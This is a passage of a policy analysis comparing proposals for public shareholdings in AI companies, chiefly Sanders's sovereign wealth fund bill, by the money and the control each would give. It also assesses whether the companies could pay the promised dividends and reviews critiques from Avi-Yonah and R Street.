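Sanders argues that the public should share in the wealth from AI models because developers trained them on the books, music, journalism and conversations of many millions of people. He also wants the votes because he expects people to lose jobs and privacy to AI. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* quotes him as saying that the public needs "the ability to stand up and say no". In an AP interview, he suggested that people such as Altman and Trump might hope to "buy off the public" with 5% of the profits, and called that and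 his own plan "two very different things".

The two plans are very different, but Sanders's reasons for wanting money and for wanting control don't show that both must come from the same shares. A tax could raise the money, and a law could let a regulator block a dangerous product.

The fund's voting power would also vary by company. It would have exactly half of the votes, enough to block any proposal but not to pass one if all other shareholders voted against it. At a company with many small investors, some wouldn't vote, so the commission could usually elect the whole board. That would be harder at Anthropic, where the Class T share elects a majority of the directors. The bill copies every class of share in proportion, so the Treasury would presumably receive a second Class T share. The Long-Term Benefit Trust would hold one and the commission the other, and the bill doesn't provide for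 a disagreement between them.

Half of the votes would still give the government far more power over a training run or a release than a 5% stake could. But the bill leaves two gaps. A well-funded lab that trained powerful models but sold little would stay below the $200 million threshold, so the commission would have no authority over it. The bill also forbids the commission from using its votes in any way that has the effect of coordinating competitors. This is meant to protect competition, but it might stop the commission from making OpenAI and Anthropic pause a dangerous kind of training at the same time. Each company would find a pause much easier to accept if its rivals had to pause too.

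### Whether the companies could pay

Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 5% annual dividend could pay everyone in America more than $1,000. The arithmetic is right, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,020 for each of 342 million residents.

Sanders's summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* promises that the fund will distribute 5% of its value each year. The bill itself only authorises Congress to spend that amount, less the fund's running costs, and Congress would have to vote to spend it. Lawmakers could put the money into health care, education or housing instead of direct payments.

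It is also unclear where the cash would come from. Roll Call reports that the fund would not be allowed to sell its shares. (The wording is a little narrower: no payout may "require" a sale, which perhaps leaves the commission free to sell for other reasons.) Sanders said the money would come from dividends, and acknowledged that many AI companies are not yet profitable. Since the fund would own the same classes of share as everyone else, a company could not pay it a dividend without paying the other half of its shareholders as much. The companies would therefore have to pay out

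$$\frac{\$350 \text{ billion}}{0.5} = \$700 \text{ billion}$$

every year. All the companies in the S&P 500 together paid about $630 billion in dividends in 2024. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), a briefing for lawmakers, cites a projection of close to $600 billion for AI-related investment in the United States in 2026. The companies could hardly pay that much in dividends and keep building at the same pace, unless they borrowed heavily.

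Anthropic, for example, would have difficulty paying a 5% dividend. Its outstanding shares were worth about $1.1 trillion at the offering price, so the dividend would cost $55 billion a year, about two-thirds of its annualised revenue of $81 billion. The company made an operating loss in the first nine months of 2026. Its $132 billion in cash and short-term investments would cover the dividend for less than two and a half years, even if it spent the money on nothing else.

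Other companies could pay more easily. If a $7 trillion fund owns half of each company, the companies must be worth $14 trillion in total, and OpenAI and Anthropic together were worth only about $1.8 trillion in June. Most of the rest would have to come from chipmakers, data centre owners and the AI businesses of larger companies, some of which are very profitable. If all of them paid out 1% of their value a year, the fund would receive $70 billion, or about $205 per resident. That is a fifth of what Sanders promises, but nearly three times what a 5% stake in five developers worth $10 trillion would pay.

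The fund could deliver the full $350 billion by selling 5% of its shares each year. But after ten years its stake would fall from 50% to about 30%, and it would lose much of its voting power. The ban on sales protects the fund's votes but makes it depend on dividends that many of the companies can't afford. A fund that only had to make money could sell shares when it needed cash.

### What the directors' mandate would cost

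The $7 trillion estimate uses the companies' current valuations, which reflect investors' expectation that directors will pursue profit. If investors came to expect the commission's directors to give up a fifth of future profits for other goals, the shares would be worth about a fifth less. The fund would shrink to $5.6 trillion, and its yearly payout to $280 billion, or about $820 per resident. Nobody knows how large the actual fall would be. The directors would have to keep the companies solvent, but a company can remain solvent for years without earning its shareholders anything.

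A lower share price does not necessarily leave the public worse off. Suppose the directors withheld a product that would have added $100 billion to a company's value, because they expected it to do more than $100 billion of harm. The fund would lose $50 billion, and its annual payout would fall by $2.5 billion, or about $7 per resident. Most people would probably accept that loss to avoid a serious danger. The cost would be far greater if investors generally expected profits to come last, because the companies would get less for every share they sold to raise money.

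Private investors would be most at risk, because they would own half of each company but could not sue the commission's directors for acting against their interests. The American Action Forum adds that the other directors might change their positions for fear of government retaliation. The Congressional Research Service says companies or their shareholders may challenge the law as unconstitutional.

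### A smaller tax paid in shares

Sanders drew on the work of two law professors, Bearer-Friend and Polcz, whose *Sharing the Algorithm* (2025) proposes that companies that own generative AI pay a one-time tax in shares instead of cash. Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026) write in *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs* that his bill took up their framework. But he went much further than *Sharing the Algorithm*, which says the tax should not give the government a controlling interest. They also want the tax to be paid only once because even a low annual rate could add up to control.

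Like Altman's levy in shares, this tax would bring in something of value even when a company is losing money, and the company would need no cash to pay it. The tax also reaches foreign investors, since new shares dilute every holder equally. But investors may put less money into AI if they expect to lose part of their stake. Bearer-Friend and Polcz concede this, but think the harm would be small compared with the problems that AI already causes.

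They describe several ways to choose the shares:

- The company could copy its existing classes in proportion. This is simple, and private investors with the same shares would have a reason to protect the dividends. But the government would get different voting rights at different companies.
- The company could move its AI business into a separate entity and give the government part of that. The public would then own only AI, but the company would find it easier to reduce the value of the government's interest, because no outside investors would hold the same shares.
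- The law could define a new kind of share with set terms, such as board seats, votes or a claim on profits.

Sanders's bill combines copying share classes with a separate AI business. A newly defined share would let lawmakers decide on the money and the votes separately, which seems the better starting point if they want them for different reasons.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz would normally have a public fund hold the shares without trading them, because the government needs the votes to influence the companies. The fund could borrow against the shares when it needed cash. But if it borrowed 5% of the value of its shares every year at 4% interest, and the shares rose by 7% a year, it would owe about 43% of their value after ten years. If the shares then lost 60%, the fund would owe more than they were worth. Its lenders might demand repayment well before that, and it would have to sell shares.

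The professors accept that the fund may earn less than a private investor, as many public pension funds do, because it would also try to reduce discrimination by AI systems and the power of a few owners. That is a reasonable choice, but it leaves less to compensate the workers and artists they want to help. They also present the tax as a supplement to regulation.

### Little cash and no golden share

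Reuven Avi-Yonah, a tax law professor at the University of Michigan, thinks this proposal is a good beginning but has doubts about both the money and the control. In *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, he points out that AI companies don't usually pay dividends, so the government would have to sell shares to raise cash and might end up with no revenue left. It could collect new shares every year instead, but that would be odd in years without profits and might eventually squeeze out the private owners.

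He overstates the danger of running out of shares, because a fund that sells a small part of its remaining shares each year always has some left. But the fund loses votes with every sale, so the objection is strongest against a proposal that, like this one, relies on the same shares for both money and influence.

Avi-Yonah compares the tax with an older proposal by Dean Baker, under which companies would give the government stock instead of paying corporate tax. At the present rate, the government would receive 21% of each company. The government already shares in companies' losses through tax deductions, but as a shareholder it could wait for a recovery and perhaps sell its stock at a gain.

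Avi-Yonah argues that the main attraction of public ownership is the power to regulate, and that limited governance rights don't provide it. He wants the government to hold a golden share in the leading AI companies, as Britain and other countries have done with privatised utilities. He is right that a golden share could stop a dangerous release and a small block of votes couldn't, although a law could stop such releases by every developer. His other argument is less convincing. In May 2026 the US government announced stakes worth $2 billion in nine quantum computing companies. Avi-Yonah suspects that it is more interested in control than in profit, and concludes that it should seek golden shares in AI companies too. But he describes no vetoes or board seats in those deals, and a shareholding alone doesn't give the government control.

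Avi-Yonah also raises a political risk that supporters of public stakes tend to ignore. If an AI company's product did serious harm and the government owned part of the company, voters might blame the government for not preventing the harm. He thinks this risk could deter politicians from taking the stake. It could also make officials more careful once the government owned the shares, but only if the shares gave them some power to act.

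### R Street's case against "golden shares"

Avi-Yonah keeps shareholdings and golden shares apart for most of his argument. R Street, a free-market think tank, treats them as the same thing in a 2026 article against public stakes in AI. Its argument has five steps:

1. The main proposal for AI companies is a partial equity stake, "known as the 'golden share'".
2. Governments that hold golden shares interfere, and even a minority stake gives control when the government also has political influence over business decisions.
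3. Deutsche Telekom, Airbus and Renault show that this leads to slow innovation and political decisions.
4. AI developers depend on speed, talent and risk-taking, which state ownership suppresses, and their products influence what people believe.
5. The United States should therefore refuse even a 5% stake in OpenAI.

R Street is wrong to treat the 5% idea as a golden share. The idea would give the public a claim on OpenAI's value but no reported veto, which is almost the reverse of the golden share in U.S. Steel. The same mistake weakens the rest of R Street's argument, which uses European governments' ordinary shareholdings as evidence about golden shares.

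R Street blames Germany's slow spread of broadband on the state's large stake in Deutsche Telekom. It argues that the company, with government backing, lobbied for rules that protected its old copper network instead of building a better one. The stake may well be part of the explanation, but R Street contrasts Germany with the competitive markets of Scandinavia, where the Norwegian state owned most of Telenor and the Swedish state was the largest shareholder in Telia. Competition and regulation must therefore explain at least some of the difference.

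Airbus is a mixed case, as R Street admits, because it became a serious rival to Boeing. In 2006 its A380 airliner fell more than two years behind schedule, and the French president and German chancellor bargained over which country would lose jobs. The head of Airbus called political interference "a poison". Yet the German federal government owned no shares in Airbus's parent company that year, and the main German stake belonged to the carmaker DaimlerChrysler. The chancellor had influence because Airbus employed thousands of Germans and depended on political support.

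The French carmaker Renault is R Street's best example. A 2014 law gave double votes to investors who had held their shares for at least two years, unless a company's shareholders opted out by a two-thirds vote. Renault's board proposed keeping one vote per share. In April 2015 the state, which owned 15% of the company, spent about $1.3 billion to raise its stake to almost 20%, and the proposal failed. The state later sold the extra shares but kept its double votes, though it agreed to limit their use on some matters.

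Double votes can give a state a much larger share of the votes than of the equity. If a state owns 15 of 100 shares and only its shares count twice, it has 30 of 115 votes, or about 26%. Its share of the votes is then 11 points higher than its share of the equity, without a golden share. R Street is also right that the French government, with a minority stake, overruled a board on a question that mattered to the government.

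So a minority stake can still give a government control, as long as the government can also use its votes or political power. France had ordinary votes, could buy more shares and had passed the law that doubled its votes. If the United States owned 5% of OpenAI in non-voting stock, it would lack votes at first, but Congress could change the law and officials could put pressure on the company. This is a good reason to make the terms of a passive stake hard to change, but it is not enough to show that every passive stake will lead to control.

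R Street's concern about what people read also deserves to be taken seriously. An official who can influence an AI developer might ask it to change how its model answers political questions, and most users would never know. But this risk is a reason to forbid such pressure on all developers, whether or not the government owns shares in them.

### Where the confusion leads

If a proposal doesn't say which right it needs, people can easily expect too much of it. Sanders's bill does this in its findings, which claim that industry leaders support a sovereign wealth fund that would give the public a "seat at the table" and help make AI safe. As evidence, the bill cites OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund and Elon Musk's call for government cheques, which are both about money. Only the third example, Anthropic's proposal for a fund that would also "shape the sector's behavior", concerns control. A 5% stake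 wouldn't make AI safer, and Sanders makes a similar point in criticising the 5% offers.

The opposite mistake is to expect revenue from a golden share. No major proposal depends on this, but some descriptions encourage it. American Action Forum, for instance, begins its account of the administration's "direct equity positions" with the golden share in U.S. Steel, as if it were an investment. Avi-Yonah suggests that the government could use a golden share to force a company to pay a dividend, although he thinks this would fit poorly with the professors' reliance on existing governance rules. The charter would have to include a power to order payments, since an ordinary veto couldn't force them, and a company losing money might have nothing to pay.

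People also reject one kind of stake because of the dangers of another. R Street does this with the 5% idea, and David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, did something similar in June. Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*, reports that Sacks warned against nationalisation and a "central government AI" that could rewrite history and enforce political conformity. His warning has some force against a fund with half of the votes and seats on every board, but much less against a small stake without votes, which is closer to what Trump was discussing with the companies.

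The most dangerous mistake would be to accept shares in place of regulation. Trump told reporters in June that if Americans benefited from AI's success, "they're going to like it better". He has also opposed AI regulation, arguing that it would hold the country back against China, as The National reports. A payment may make people like AI more, but it doesn't protect them from a dangerous model. Holding shares could even make regulation less likely, because the government would have a financial reason to help the company grow. A 2% stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026). No developer is known to have offered shares in return for lighter rules, but lawmakers should watch for such a bargain. They can avoid it by deciding on the safety rules first and treating any shares as a separate matter.

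The table lists the main proposals by the rights they would create. Several depend on a national fund that the government has not created. American Action Forum notes that Trump called for one in a February 2025 executive order.

| Proposal | Money | Control | Holder | Payout rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund | Returns on a diversified fund | None proposed | A national fund | Could pay citizens directly; no fixed rate |
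| Altman's 5% idea | 5% of each leading developer | None reported | A fund like Alaska's | Not settled |
| Altman's levy in shares | 2.5% of a company's value each year | Votes build up unless the stock is non-voting | A national fund | A yearly payment to every adult |
| Trump administration's talks | Voluntary stakes of unknown size | None reported | Children's accounts or a sovereign wealth fund | Generally from age 18, or not settled |
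| Baker's stock in place of tax | 21% of each company at the present tax rate | None | The government | The ordinary budget |
| Sanders bill | 50% of each large AI company | Half of the votes, and directors with public goals | A public fund under an independent commission | Up to 5% of the fund's value a year, if Congress approves |
| Bearer-Friend and Polcz | A minority stake; rate left open | Limited governance rights | A public fund, or citizens directly | Payments or public spending; no fixed rate |
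| Avi-Yonah | Shares, with little cash expected | A golden share | The government | None |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | 5% of Anthropic, possibly more later | None for the public | Anthropic | Anthropic decides |
| Musk's pledge | One SpaceX share per child | None in practice | Each child | Each child keeps what the share earns |
| Amodei's proposals | Taxes on AI companies | A legal power to block dangerous models | No public shareholding | Basic income if AI displaces many workers |
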